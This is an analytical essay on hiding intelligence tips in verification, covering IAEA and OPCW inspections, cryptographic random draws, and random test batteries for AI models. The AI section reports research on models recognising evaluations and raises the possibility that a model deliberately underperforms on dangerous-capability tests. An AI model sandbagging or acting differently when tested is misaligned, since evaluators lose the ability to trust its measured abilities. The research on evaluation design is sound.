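An intelligence service deciding whether to share a tip can calculate the selection ratio itself, and a friendly explanation probably won't sway it. Any part of the Bangladesh increase that came from the reassuring script therefore probably won't carry over to intelligence services, and nobody knows how large that part was. The part that came from real deniability should carry over better, since a service that understands the odds ought to care about them at least as much as a worker does.

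Richter and Kusner's model comes closer to arms control, because the adversary is the audited organisation itself. They cite research showing that whistleblowers' reports lead to more intensive auditing, so an organisation has good reason to look for a link between the two. But they tested their method only in simulations, because they could not get data from real audits.

Their guarantee also has limits that would matter to an intelligence service. It protects each report separately, so it weakens in proportion to the number of reports from the same person. With a limit of 6 percentage points per report, three reports from one source can change the probability of a pattern of audits by up to 18 points. An intelligence service may want to send many tips from one well-placed agent. The guarantee also does not cover leaks from access records, or audits so narrow that they reveal what the auditor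 was looking for.

A direct test for arms control would have to include someone trying to work out which visits were prompted by intelligence. An inspectorate could run this as an exercise, using a realistic sequence of visits in which a few were prompted by invented tips. It would show the full sequence to a team playing the inspected state. The team would know where its own forbidden work was, and after each visit it would estimate the probability that a tip had prompted it. The organisers could then compare those estimates with the truth and with what Bayes' rule predicts. They could repeat the exercise, also telling the team what the inspectors asked for and what equipment they brought, to find out how much more a day on site reveals.

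Public records of real inspections could not easily replace such an exercise, because an inspectorate that wants to protect its sources won't publish which visits followed tips. A government that has caught an informant may also want to keep its method secret.

Even a well-designed scheme works only if the people running it follow the rules. In Bangladesh, one interviewer did not follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers had to discard all 101 of that person's interviews. The researchers found the problem by checking the data, but the workers had no way to check and had to trust that the system really changed some of the answers. An intelligence service is likely to ask for better proof that an inspectorate's random visits are as frequent and random as the inspectorate claims.

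## Can a draw be open to checking and still conceal a tip?

Both intelligence services and inspected states want proof that an inspectorate's random visits are random. The states want it because they suspect other governments of steering inspectors towards them. But if the inspectorate proves that every site had an equal chance of being chosen, it also proves that no tip influenced the choice. A checkable draw can hide a tip only if the states agree beforehand that some sites may be more likely to be chosen than others and that they won't learn which.

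### Three ways to use a tip

The inspectorate could announce a draw in which every site has an equal chance, then secretly add the suspect plant to the result. It could announce a weighted draw and keep the weights secret. Or it could run a routine programme without saying whether it picks sites at random or why it chose any of them.

| | Equal draw, secretly overridden | Weighted draw, secret weights | Routine programme without reasons |
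|---|---|---|---|
| Is it honest? | No | Yes, if the inspectorate says beforehand that tips can affect the weights | Yes, as long as nobody calls the choice random |
| Is it legal at OCPFs? | No, the treaty requires a real draw | Possibly, if the members accept the new weights | No, the treaty requires a draw |
| Is it legal at nuclear plants? | Hard to defend for unannounced inspections, which must follow random sampling | Arguably, even for unannounced inspections | Yes, for announced inspections within the agreed limits |
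| What if it comes out? | States can doubt every past draw | States learn whom the inspectorate suspected, but not that it lied | States learn that a tip played a part, which the inspectorate never denied |

One added visit among 128 would be almost impossible to spot in the statistics, so a secret override would more likely be exposed by a leaked file or an unhappy employee. The inspectorate would then struggle to show that the other 127 visits were drawn at random. If a state asks to check the draw, the inspectorate also has to refuse or stop overriding it, because the check would expose the override.

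The OPCW's members would have to make a new decision to allow secret weights in the draw for OCPFs, because secretly departing from the published formula would be as dishonest as overriding the draw.

The IAEA's practice is closest to the routine programme in which inspectors give no reasons for their visits. The agency has some discretion over its visits and says openly that it uses information from other states.

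### Proving that everyone had the same chance

In Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten explains how airport security could prove that it searches passengers at random. His example is the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. It gives each passenger a 5 per cent chance of an extra search, and the method has four steps:

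1. Before the checkpoint opens, the TSA picks a secret number, R, and commits to it. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope in public view, because nobody else can read the number inside and the TSA can't change it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q. The sum of R and Q is the key for the day.
3. When a passenger arrives, the TSA puts the key and the passenger's name into a published selection function, which answers yes or no. For any key, it answers yes to a random-looking 5 per cent of names.
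4. At the end of the day the TSA opens the envelope. Passengers can add R to Q, run the function on their own names, and compare the answer with what happened at the checkpoint.

Passengers can't predict a search because they don't learn R until the evening, and the TSA can't rig the key because it sealed R before anyone rolled the dice. If the TSA searches someone the function didn't select, that person can prove it to everyone else. The method therefore detects cheating afterwards but doesn't prevent it. The name has to be unique and outside the passenger's control, or people could look for an alias that escapes the search. For a chemical plant, a fixed site number would work.

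Suppose an inspectorate used this method for 4,000 plants, each with a 3 per cent chance of a visit in a year. If it got a tip about one plant and sent inspectors regardless of the draw, the draw would have selected that plant anyway in 3 cases out of 100. In the other 97, the state would have proof by the end of the year that the plant had not been chosen at random. Keeping the envelope sealed for ten years might give the source time to leave the country, but the inspectorate would still have lied and would eventually have to publish the evidence.

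A reader asked Felten how the TSA could use a secret list of people it always searches. He replied that the result of a selection unavoidably reveals some information. The list itself can stay mostly secret, though. The TSA could commit to it with a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces a list to one short code, and later prove that a particular person was or wasn't on the list without showing the other names.

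Proof of whether he was on the list of people named in tips would help a passenger who wanted to know why staff had searched him, but offering states similar proof about their plants would be dangerous for an inspectorate. If it proved to innocent states that their plants weren't on the list, its refusal to do so for a guilty state would reveal the tip, so it would have to refuse every state.

### Proving that no chance was too high

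An inspectorate that uses tips can't prove that every plant had its normal chance of being selected. It could instead try to prove that no plant's chance was more than three times its normal one, which would also limit the selection ratio to three.

Opening the envelope at the end of the year would undo this concealment. Suppose that the selection function gives each plant a random-looking number between 0 and 100 and selects the plant if the number is below its percentage chance. A plant with a 3 per cent base rate is selected if its number is below 3. If a tip triples its chance, it is selected if its number is below 9. A state that can calculate the number and gets 7 knows that the inspectorate raised the plant's chance, because the plant would otherwise not have been selected. Two-thirds of visits to plants with tripled chances would reveal the tip.

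A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem. This is a cryptographic method for convincing somebody that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing the numbers. An inspectorate could use it as follows:

1. It publishes every plant's base rate and seals every plant's actual chance in a separate envelope.
2. It proves that no sealed chance is more than three times the base rate or less than 98 per cent of it, and that the chances add up to the agreed number of visits.
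3. It seals its own secret number, delegates from the member states roll the dice, and the two numbers make the key.
4. At the end of the year it proves that its visits followed from the sealed chances and the key, without opening any of the envelopes.

The lower limit on each plant's chance of selection keeps the inspectorate from quietly exempting a friendly state's plants. It also restricts how many tips the inspectorate can act on through the draw. If no plant may lose more than 2 per cent of its chance in a programme of 120 visits to 4,000 plants, the inspectorate can shift about 2.4 visits to other plants, enough to triple the chances of about 40 of them.

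Such a proof would partly reassure both sides. An inspected state would know that no government could more than triple a plant's chance of being drawn, and an intelligence service would know that the choice of a plant could reveal only a limited amount. Drawing every month instead of every year would let a new tip take effect within weeks. But the average wait for a visit would still be long, and inspectors would still give clues on site.

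The proof also can't show that a raised chance reflects a real tip. Staff could triple a plant's chance because a government told them to. The inspectorate could prove that it had stayed within a further limit on each country's expected visits, but this would work badly for countries with few plants. Tripling one plant's chance adds 2 per cent to expected visits in a country with 100 similar plants, but triples them in a country with only one.

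The file of secret weights would be another weakness, since it would list every plant that the inspectorate had a tip about. Raising a few other plants' chances of being selected at random would hardly protect the tips if the file leaked. If a government was hiding something at just one plant and found that plant among the 40 listed out of 4,000, it would suspect a tip rather than a coincidence.

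Finally, diplomats who can't follow the mathematics would have to trust somebody who can. One reader of Felten's post preferred a box at a Mexican airport, where travellers press a button and a sign tells them to pass or go for inspection. Anyone can understand the box, although travellers still have to trust that nobody has tampered with it. But it can't handle secret weights. It may be hard to persuade governments to accept a weighted draw that only cryptographers can check, since they couldn't agree on the simpler Swiss and American proposal.

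### The IAEA and other states' intelligence

The IAEA's members began a similar argument in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Maslov and Ustinov (2020), two Russian diplomats in Vienna writing in a personal capacity, describe it in *IAEA Verification Activities*. In December 1991 the agency's head, Hans Blix, told its Board of Governors that information about where to look had been decisive in Iraq, and that an agency relying on what Baghdad told it would have been a "paper tiger". He proposed that two specialists, reporting directly to him, should receive and assess information from other states, including intelligence. The agency could then start by asking the suspected state for an explanation.

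Western governments supported the plan. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, objected that the agency would become another Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services. In February 1992 the Board compromised. It reaffirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information and visit additional places, and decided that inspectors should check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. But it did not take up Blix's call for all members to hand over what they knew about one another. The agency began collecting such information anyway, and by 2010 the treaty's members were formally calling on each other to share their concerns with the agency.

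The argument resumed in 2012 over what the agency calls the state-level concept. Under this concept, inspectors adjust their inspections to a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, instead of mechanically applying the same criteria to every plant of a given type. After two years of questions from members, the IAEA explained the concept in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). By then it had written individual approaches for 53 states, all under integrated safeguards.

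The agency uses three kinds of information: what the state itself provides, what the agency's own inspections and analysis produce, and everything else. The third kind includes scientific papers, satellite images and "third party information", which another state, an organisation or a private person supplies about the state. The first two kinds make up the great majority. The agency receives around 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports a year, while third-party information is "a very small part" of the total. Some third-party information has turned out to be accurate and some not credible.

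These proportions measure how much material comes from each source, not its importance. One address from an intelligence service can matter more to an investigation than 100,000 correct accounting entries. Maslov and Ustinov say that almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance have relied on information from third parties.

The IAEA also promised several limits:

- It would use only six factors to tailor its approach to a state, such as the type of agreement, the state's nuclear industry and its cooperation with inspectors. None of the six is a tip.
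- It would not act on any piece of information without thorough analysis.
- Within the department that runs inspections, only staff who needed the information for their work would see it.
- Before changing how it carried out inspections, it would consult the state.

Tips can still influence what inspectors do. For every state, a group of staff evaluates all the information together, which determines what activities the agency carries out there. If a tip raises a question, the agency may send a letter, carry out an inspection or ask for access under the Additional Protocol.

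But the agency says that when it follows up third-party information, its first step is always to approach the state directly. This reassures governments that fear a surprise based on a rival's accusations, and is almost the opposite of hiding a tip in a routine visit. The promise to consult has a similar effect, since the agency could hardly respond to a tip by inspecting a plant more often without discussing the change with the state. In answering its critics, the agency gave up some of the cover that its discretion might have provided.

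### Russia's test

Russia wanted more. According to Maslov and Ustinov, it argued that the agency should use third-party information to plan inspections, and especially to draw conclusions, only if it was ready to defend that information in an open discussion with its members. They also wanted a detailed description of how the agency filters and checks what it receives. Western governments dismissed such proposals as "micromanagement" and a sign of distrust. Christopher Ford, a senior American official, accused Russia of trying to undermine the agency's ability to evaluate all available information, and said this would undercut decades of progress.

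Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, thought that Russia was asking good questions that the agency had to answer. Some Russian experts believed the West had pushed Russia aside after the Cold War, and Russian diplomats knew that former staff of American government laboratories and agencies had done much to shape the new approach. Western observers complained that Russia was too aggressive and political at a technical symposium, but participants in technical meetings found it constructive. Russia had itself used the practice it was criticising. In the early 1990s it disclosed information about South Africa's past nuclear weapons work, and in 2002 it gave the agency information that supported the agency's doubts about American allegations that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme.

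The Iraqi example supports both sides, because it shows that a powerful state can promote a false allegation and that the agency may need another state's intelligence to recognise it as false.

Russia still held this position in 2026. At that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, Mikhail Kondratenkov repeated the demand for open debate (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). He said the state-level approaches would remain "merely an experiment" by the agency and interested states until the Board received a full report and made a decision.

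### Iran's charges

The dispute intensified when Israel publicised its own tip. In April 2018 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had stolen half a ton of Iranian documents about a nuclear weapons programme. Israel passed them to the IAEA, and that September Netanyahu complained that the agency hadn't asked Iran any questions about them. Yukiya Amano, who then headed the agency, replied that it sent inspectors only when needed and took no information at face value.

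By 2020 the agency was asking for access to two undeclared locations. Iran answered that the agency must give reasons for any request, and that being sent papers based on fabricated intelligence did not oblige it to do anything. The Board called on Iran to give access, but had to vote on a safeguards resolution for the first time in almost ten years. Russia and China voted against it, and seven members abstained. A random draw could have hidden very little, because Netanyahu had already said publicly that Israel had the documents.

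Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA made the charge in more detail in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The mission said that the agency's main assessments came entirely from Israeli material, including photographs whose authenticity the mission doubted, and that the agency had provided no detailed information with its questions about nuclear material. In a statement to the Board, reproduced on the website Iran Watch, Russia had also argued that third-party information was not a reliable basis for the agency's conclusions.

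The agency says that it did give Iran such details, and its case doesn't rest on Israeli papers alone, because its inspectors found uranium particles on site. Iran attributes the particles at two of the locations to sabotage. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls the agency's evaluation of all relevant information "essential". The Board had asked for an assessment "based on all information available", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). After Israel attacked Iran that June, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that he would not judge Israel's intelligence and wasn't familiar with its internal reports, according to TASS's *Grossi fails to confirm Israeli intel findings on Iran's nuclear program*.

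More recently, Iran has also accused the agency of passing information in the other direction, to Iran's enemies. In September 2026 it said that breaches of confidentiality at the agency had helped saboteurs attack nuclear sites (IRNA, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026). Two months later the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of relaying information to those enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). An earlier attempt to prove collusion between Grossi and Israel relied on leaked documents, at least some of them public records of his visits, according to The Jerusalem Post.

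The IAEA told its members in May 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*. Iran called the accusation slanderous.

At the Board's meeting in September 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) called the agency's reporting unprofessional and politically influenced, while the EU (2026) expressed full support for its "professional, independent and impartial work". Hiding the reason for a visit would do little to settle this dispute, because a government that expects inspectors' findings to help its enemies choose bombing targets will object to the visit whatever prompted it.

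### How much should an inspectorate explain?

One argument for stating reasons is that only a few states have spy satellites and large intelligence services, so if their tips decide where inspectors go, their rivals will receive most of the extra visits. A state also risks little by sending a false tip that stays secret, and the accused state can't rebut evidence it doesn't know about. An inspectorate can lose its reputation for independence through close ties to a few governments, as UNSCOM did.

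The case against Russia's test is that the reason for an inspection often identifies the source of the tip. The agency couldn't use a tip that was unsafe to show to the Board's 35 members, some of them friends of the suspected state, so intelligence services would send only what they could safely make public. The agency would be left mainly with what states declare and what it can find for itself, which wasn't enough in Iraq. If Iran really has been reading the agency's confidential documents, even a written explanation that stays inside the agency may not be safe.

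A limit on secret weights would address much of the first concern. Suppose that a few powerful states send 30 tips a year, all about their rivals' plants, to an inspectorate that makes 120 visits a year to 4,000 plants. If every tip led to a visit, those plants would receive about 29 extra visits, nearly a quarter of the total. If each tip could at most triple a plant's chance of a visit, from 3 to 9 per cent, they would receive fewer than two extra visits.

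Russia's test is also more reasonable for conclusions than for visits. A finding of non-compliance can take a state to the Security Council, and the state should be able to answer the evidence. A routine visit takes up some of an innocent operator's time and may clear the plant of suspicion. An inspectorate could therefore let undisclosed tips influence its choice of sites within an agreed limit, but base its findings only on evidence it can show, such as samples and records from the visit. It would then have to defend in open debate only its rule for using tips, not each tip. Russia would probably still object, since its test also covers the planning of inspections.

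## Would a random battery of tests hide what an evaluator suspects about an AI model?

Suppose that two rival states agree to keep certain dangerous abilities out of their AI models and to test each other's models for them. One state's evaluators get a tip that one of the other state's models has become very good at attacking the software that runs power grids. If they test it only on 100 tasks about power grids, they reveal their suspicion as plainly as inspectors who ask for one storage building by number. The other state can then look for the source of the tip or try to hide the ability before the next test. A joint body that tested models for both states would have the same problem whenever one of them sent it a tip.

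The evaluators could use a random battery instead. The two states would agree beforehand on a large pool of tasks, sort it by subject, and draw the tasks for each test at random. Power grids would be one subject among many and would come up whether or not anyone had a tip. This idea is an extrapolation from arms control. Published proposals for verifying AI agreements also use random sampling, but for other purposes.

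### How many tasks would hide a hundred?

Suppose that the pool covers 40 subjects of equal size and the evaluators draw 1,000 tasks, with every subject equally likely each time. A subject then gets 25 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 1/40 × 39/40) ≈ 4.9

In about 97 per cent of draws, the number of tasks on power grids will be between 15 and 35.

Twenty-five tasks measure an ability only roughly. If the model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is 10 percentage points, and the evaluators need 100 tasks to halve that. But 100 tasks on power grids in a battery of 1,000 would be 15 standard deviations above the average, too many to attribute to chance. The evaluators would have to draw about 4,000 tasks in all for 100 on power grids to look ordinary.

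They could raise the weight of power grids by only a fifth, which would give the subject about 30 tasks instead of 25. By Bayes' rule, a host that had put the chance of a tip at 5 per cent should raise it only to about 8 per cent on seeing 30. But the evaluators would gain little, because the standard error falls only from 10 points to 9. If they do the same in 12 monthly batteries, the host will see about 360 power-grid tasks instead of the 300 it expected, and should then put the chance of a tip at about 95 per cent.

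The evaluators would do better to include all 40 subjects every time than to draw subjects by lot. They could give each subject 100 tasks and choose only the tasks within it at random. The number of power-grid tasks would then never change, so it could not reveal anything. An inspectorate can't do the equivalent, because it can't visit 4,000 chemical plants a year.

If 4,000 tasks are too many, the evaluators can test some of the subjects in depth each time, usually choosing them by lot but always including power grids when they have a tip. The table gives 100 tasks to each chosen subject and again starts from a suspicion of 5 per cent:

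| Subjects in each test | Tasks in all | Selection ratio | Suspicion after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 17% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2 | 10% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1 | 5% |

Once the pool exists, a longer test mostly takes more computer time. If each task cost $2 to run and mark, the 3,900 tasks that hide the 100 would cost $7,800. Tasks that take a model hours or need an expert to mark them might cost $200 each, or $780,000 in all, which a government worried about its power grid might well pay.

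Evaluators who can wait may not need a longer test. Four monthly batteries of 1,000 tasks contain about 100 on power grids without any change to how tasks are drawn, whereas waiting for a particular chemical plant to come up for inspection could take decades. But the host may have changed the model in the meantime, and an average over four versions could miss an ability that only the latest one has.

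These figures are for a tip about a whole subject, but a real tip would probably be narrower, say about one type of control device, and so harder to hide. The host knows exactly what it is hiding, so it will count the tasks on that device rather than on power grids in general. If each of the 40 subjects contains 25 skills this narrow, giving every skill 100 tasks would take 100,000 tasks.

Evaluators might need fewer tasks if they only want to know whether the ability exists. If a model with the ability solves half of the relevant tasks, the chance that it fails ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000, so ten tasks per skill would be enough, or 10,000 tasks for 1,000 skills. This assumes that the model performs as well as it can.

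A tip about an ability that nobody put in the pool has no cover, like a tip about an undeclared site.

### What the host sees

The developer hosting the model can usually read an evaluator's tasks as well as count them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators mostly test models through the developer's API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account (METR, 2026). According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), testing through an API shows the developer every prompt in plain text. The developer can promise not to keep records, but the evaluator has to trust it to keep that promise.

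Evaluators already have another reason to keep their tests private, since test questions can end up in the next model's training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls it a "mutual privacy problem" when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. It gives the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark whose organisers ran OpenAI's o3 on a semi-private set of questions and held back the fully private set. An intelligence tip also fits this definition, because the evaluator knows it and the host would like to.

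The host can see even more under the newest forms of access. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to get "employee-like access" to the company. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic's chief executive had earlier promised such evaluators company laptops and desks in its offices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with pilots for METR and three other organisations.

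Embedded evaluators can learn things they couldn't learn through an API, but they tell the host what they are looking for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) names four areas that its team of six will examine at OpenAI over four months, all concerned with whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on devices that OpenAI supplies. They may run some evaluations of their own but must ask OpenAI for any further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

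That openness makes the company more accountable, and these evaluators have no informants to protect. But it would expose the suspicions of a state acting on a tip, because asking for the logs of one experiment reveals as much as asking to inspect one building. Conversations could also expose them. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before talking in any depth with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

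A state that found what it was looking for might also be unable to show it to anyone. In METR's first report under its new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Fake web searches

People have already tried to hide their real web searches among fake ones. TrackMeNot, a browser extension, sends search engines a stream of fake queries in the user's name. It came out in 2006, after AOL had published the search histories of about 650,000 people.

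The first version of TrackMeNot picked its fake queries from a fixed list of words. Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum explain in *TrackMeNot* (2011) that a search engine could therefore be sure any query outside the list was real. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they added a few specially written power-grid tasks to a battery, because the host knows the agreed pool and could pick them out.

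Later versions of TrackMeNot took their words from news feeds and kept changing them. In *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) tested whether they could still pick out the real searches by meaning alone. They ran the extension on three people's computers for at least three days. Then they measured how closely related each pair of queries was, grouped the queries accordingly, and guessed that the largest group was the person's own. The guess made sense because people often search for several related things in a row, while the extension picked its fake searches one at a time at random.

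| Queries in the set | Share of guesses that were right | Share of real queries found |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 100% | 15% |
| 131 | 100% | 25% |
| 305 | 87% | 19% |
| 600 | 13% | 7% |

The method found only a few of the real queries, five in the smallest set, but nearly all the queries it picked were real until the set became large. With 600 queries, the fakes formed groups of their own and its guesses were nearly always wrong. Three users are too few to prove much. A machine-learning filter that Toubiana and colleagues describe recognised fakes very well but also threw out about half of the real queries. They add that the filter's developers never restarted their browsers, so the extension couldn't refresh its words.

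A host could identify the subject from one group of the tasks that matter to the evaluators, without finding them all. Al-Rfou' and colleagues' result therefore suggests that evaluators should avoid giving related tasks one after another, and that a long battery protects them better than a short one.

In other ways evaluators are better off than TrackMeNot users. The tasks they care about come from the same pool and the same draw as all the others, so a filter can't pick them out by their wording. The other tasks aren't really fakes either, since evaluators want to know how good the model is at any dangerous subject.

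Toubiana and colleagues also distinguish between hiding a search within a topic and hiding the topic itself. Somebody who doesn't mind being known as a football fan can hide an interest in one club with a few extra queries about others. Hiding an interest in football takes many more queries on many more topics, and they call it "fundamentally hard" to guarantee this strongly against a powerful opponent. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a completely secure scheme is impossible, because the real and dummy queries would have to be indistinguishable. Evaluators with a tip need to hide the topic. The equal quotas do this by testing all 40 subjects as heavily as the suspected one, which works only because somebody has listed the subjects in advance.

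*Your Interests According to Google* (2016) says that dummy searches can also be filtered out by comparing a person's whole profile with ordinary ones. A host could similarly compare its battery of tests with others if it learned what the evaluators had asked other countries' models. If only its own battery had many questions about power grids, the difference would be hard to explain, so the evaluators should use the same topic quotas everywhere.

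Toubiana and colleagues hoped that if enough people used the extension, even people who didn't use it could deny having made a search. Their argument holds only if whoever reads the records must avoid accusing the wrong person, and a government looking for a leak may not be that careful.

### Models that recognise a test

The model reads the tasks as well, and recent research suggests that models often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple statistical detector to the internal states of six models, training it to tell test prompts from ordinary users' prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, the detector would rank the two correctly more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal states therefore contain some information about the difference, but this doesn't prove that the models use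 it.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises research finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the precise purpose of alignment tests. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested in 2 per cent of cases early in one stage of its training and in over 20 per cent later.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one study, reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

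If a model can tell what a test is for, the host can have it sort 4,000 tasks by purpose in an afternoon, so the evaluators can't rely on the battery's length to prevent a close reading. The sorting would still reveal only the agreed number of tasks on each agreed subject, so these quotas matter more than the length.

The other effect is worse because it can distort the test result. A model that recognises a test of a dangerous ability might do badly on purpose, whether or not the host trained it to. Random selection can hide which subject the evaluators care about, but it doesn't prevent this, because the model can still recognise every task in the pool as a test.

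### Follow-up questions

The evaluators will also want to follow up on what they find. If the model does surprisingly well on three power-grid tasks, they will want to try thirty harder ones, and the host will see them do it.

In adaptive computerised exams, the computer chooses each question based on the candidate's answers so far. The two states could agree on a similar rule before any test, for instance that a model gets 25 tasks in each of the 40 subjects and another 75 in any subject where it solves more than 60 per cent. A follow-up on power grids would then show only that the model had done well in that subject, which the host already knows from reading the answers.

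The rule would also save effort. If the model passed the 60 per cent mark in ten subjects, the whole test would take 1,750 tasks instead of 4,000, and the evaluators would still get their 100 on power grids. But a model that did badly on purpose in the first round would avoid the second round. Evaluators who wanted to pursue a hunch about a subject the rule hadn't selected would have to give up their cover.

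Exam designers also try to keep questions from being overused. If the computer always picks the most informative question for each candidate, the same few questions go to everyone, and people can memorise them and pass them on, a danger that *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) discusses. One common remedy is the Sympson-Hetter method, which *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) explains. After the computer picks a question, a second check decides whether the candidate gets it. If the computer would pick a question for 60 per cent of candidates and the limit is 20 per cent, the question is used a third of the times it is picked. The method keeps popular questions from appearing too often but does little to bring rarely picked ones into use.

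*Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) describes a simpler scheme that resembles the random battery. It sets each subject's share of the exam and a limit π on the proportion of candidates who may see any one question. It then draws each exam's questions at random from a larger stock. No question will exceed the limit if each subject's stock is at least 1/π times the number of questions the exam takes from it.

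With 40 subjects, 100 tasks in each and a limit of 10 per cent, the two states would need a stock of 40,000 tasks. That would be enough for an exam board, which only has to protect its questions from the next candidate. But here the host sees a new test every month and may keep the tasks, so after a year it would have read about 72 per cent of the stock. The states would have to keep writing new tasks or find a way to stop the host from reading them.

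These exam methods protect the questions rather than the examiner's motives, and candidates don't usually wonder who informed on them. To hide what an evaluator suspects, a random battery would borrow the exams' fixed share of questions for each subject.

### Writing the pool together

The pool itself reveals information about whoever wrote it. A state that can write 1,000 difficult tasks about one branch of weapons chemistry shows how much it knows about that branch, and a subject with only easy tasks suggests a gap in what the state can test. If one state wrote the whole pool, its choice of subjects would also hint at what it was worried about.

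A jointly written pool of tasks would make the evaluators' suspicions harder to infer. Each state could write half of the tasks in every subject, and the two would negotiate the list of subjects, with both sides making requests. But the host would know its own half in advance and could prepare for it. To include 100 tasks on power grids that the host had not written, the battery would need 200 on that subject, or 8,000 across all 40 subjects.

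The states would also have to agree on when to change the pool. If one of them asked for a new subject partway through the year, the other would wonder what had prompted the request. They could limit changes to a fixed date each year and accept a certain number of new subjects from each side without asking why. A state that received a tip just after that date would then have to wait almost a year to act on it, or act without cover.

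Some states may refuse to share a pool of tests because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, good tests of dangerous abilities can contain dangerous information. A state would hesitate to give a rival 500 well-made problems in weapons chemistry.

### Tests that the host cannot read

Both states might prefer to run the tests on a computer that neither can look into. A secure enclave is a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which each side can check before sending anything to it.

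Trask and colleagues used one to test a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on questions that Google couldn't see:

1. One side starts the enclave, and both check its fingerprint.
2. The model's owner sends in the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions, each over an encrypted connection.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. It may leave parts of its own blacked out, as long as the hidden parts can use only approved functions that can't send data out.
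4. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or to both, as they agreed beforehand.

The questions came from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed. They covered topics including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private test on the same model. An earlier trial by the UK's institute and Anthropic had used a public model and public biology questions as stand-ins for secret ones. That trial took under two hours once everything was set up, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

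If such a system worked between rival states, the evaluators could send in 100 tasks, all about power grids. The host would learn that a test had taken place but not its subject, so the evaluators would not need to hide that subject among 39 others.

The host state might well object to tests it can't see, because a model can contain secrets and the tests might extract them. Agreeing on a pool of tasks would meet that objection, since the host would know every task that could come up. The enclave would still hide which ones were used, so the evaluators could weight the draw as heavily as they liked toward tasks related to their suspicions. They would no longer need to run many tests to hide those suspicions.

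Evaluators would still have to watch for small leaks. The host may be able to see how long the test ran, so every test should have the same number of tasks. Scores can also reveal information. If the host learns that its model scored 37 per cent on power grids, it can work out that there were more than 25 tasks, because a score out of 25 is always a multiple of 4 per cent. It would be safer to send the scores only to the evaluators, or to tell the host only whether the model passed or failed.

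The bigger difficulty is trusting the machine. An enclave protects both sides only if the chipmaker and the company that runs the computer don't conspire against one of them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. Some of its code was also too hard to open to inspection, which the evaluators accepted. Two companies on good terms can accept such gaps, but rival states probably would not, especially since the chips in the pilot came from Intel and Nvidia, which are both American.

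Another limitation is that the pilot used a single graphics processor, while the largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many processors working together. The technology slows the computation by less than 5 per cent, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would show each side only the final result and prove that the test had run on the right model. Without that proof, the owner could swap in a different version, as Bucknall and colleagues warn. Even perfect hardware would test only the models that the host disclosed.

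### Chance in proposals for AI agreements

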